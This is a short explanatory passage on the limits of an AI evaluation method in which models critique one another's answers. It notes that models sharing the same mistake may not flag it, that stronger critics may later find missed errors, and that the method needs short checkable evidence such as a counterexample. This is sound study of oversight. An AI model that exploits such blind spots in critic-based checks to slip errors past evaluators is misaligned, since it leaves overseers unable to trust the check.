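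The low rate among the strongest models may mean that nearly all their answers were correct, but it could also reflect shared mistakes, since two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other and are unlikely to criticize each other for it. Evaluators can later run stronger critics on the same questions and may find errors in answers that no critic has yet refuted. The method also works only where short, checkable evidence, such as a counterexample or a failed test, can prove an answer wrong. A weak essay or a poor research plan often contains no single error that can be proved this way.
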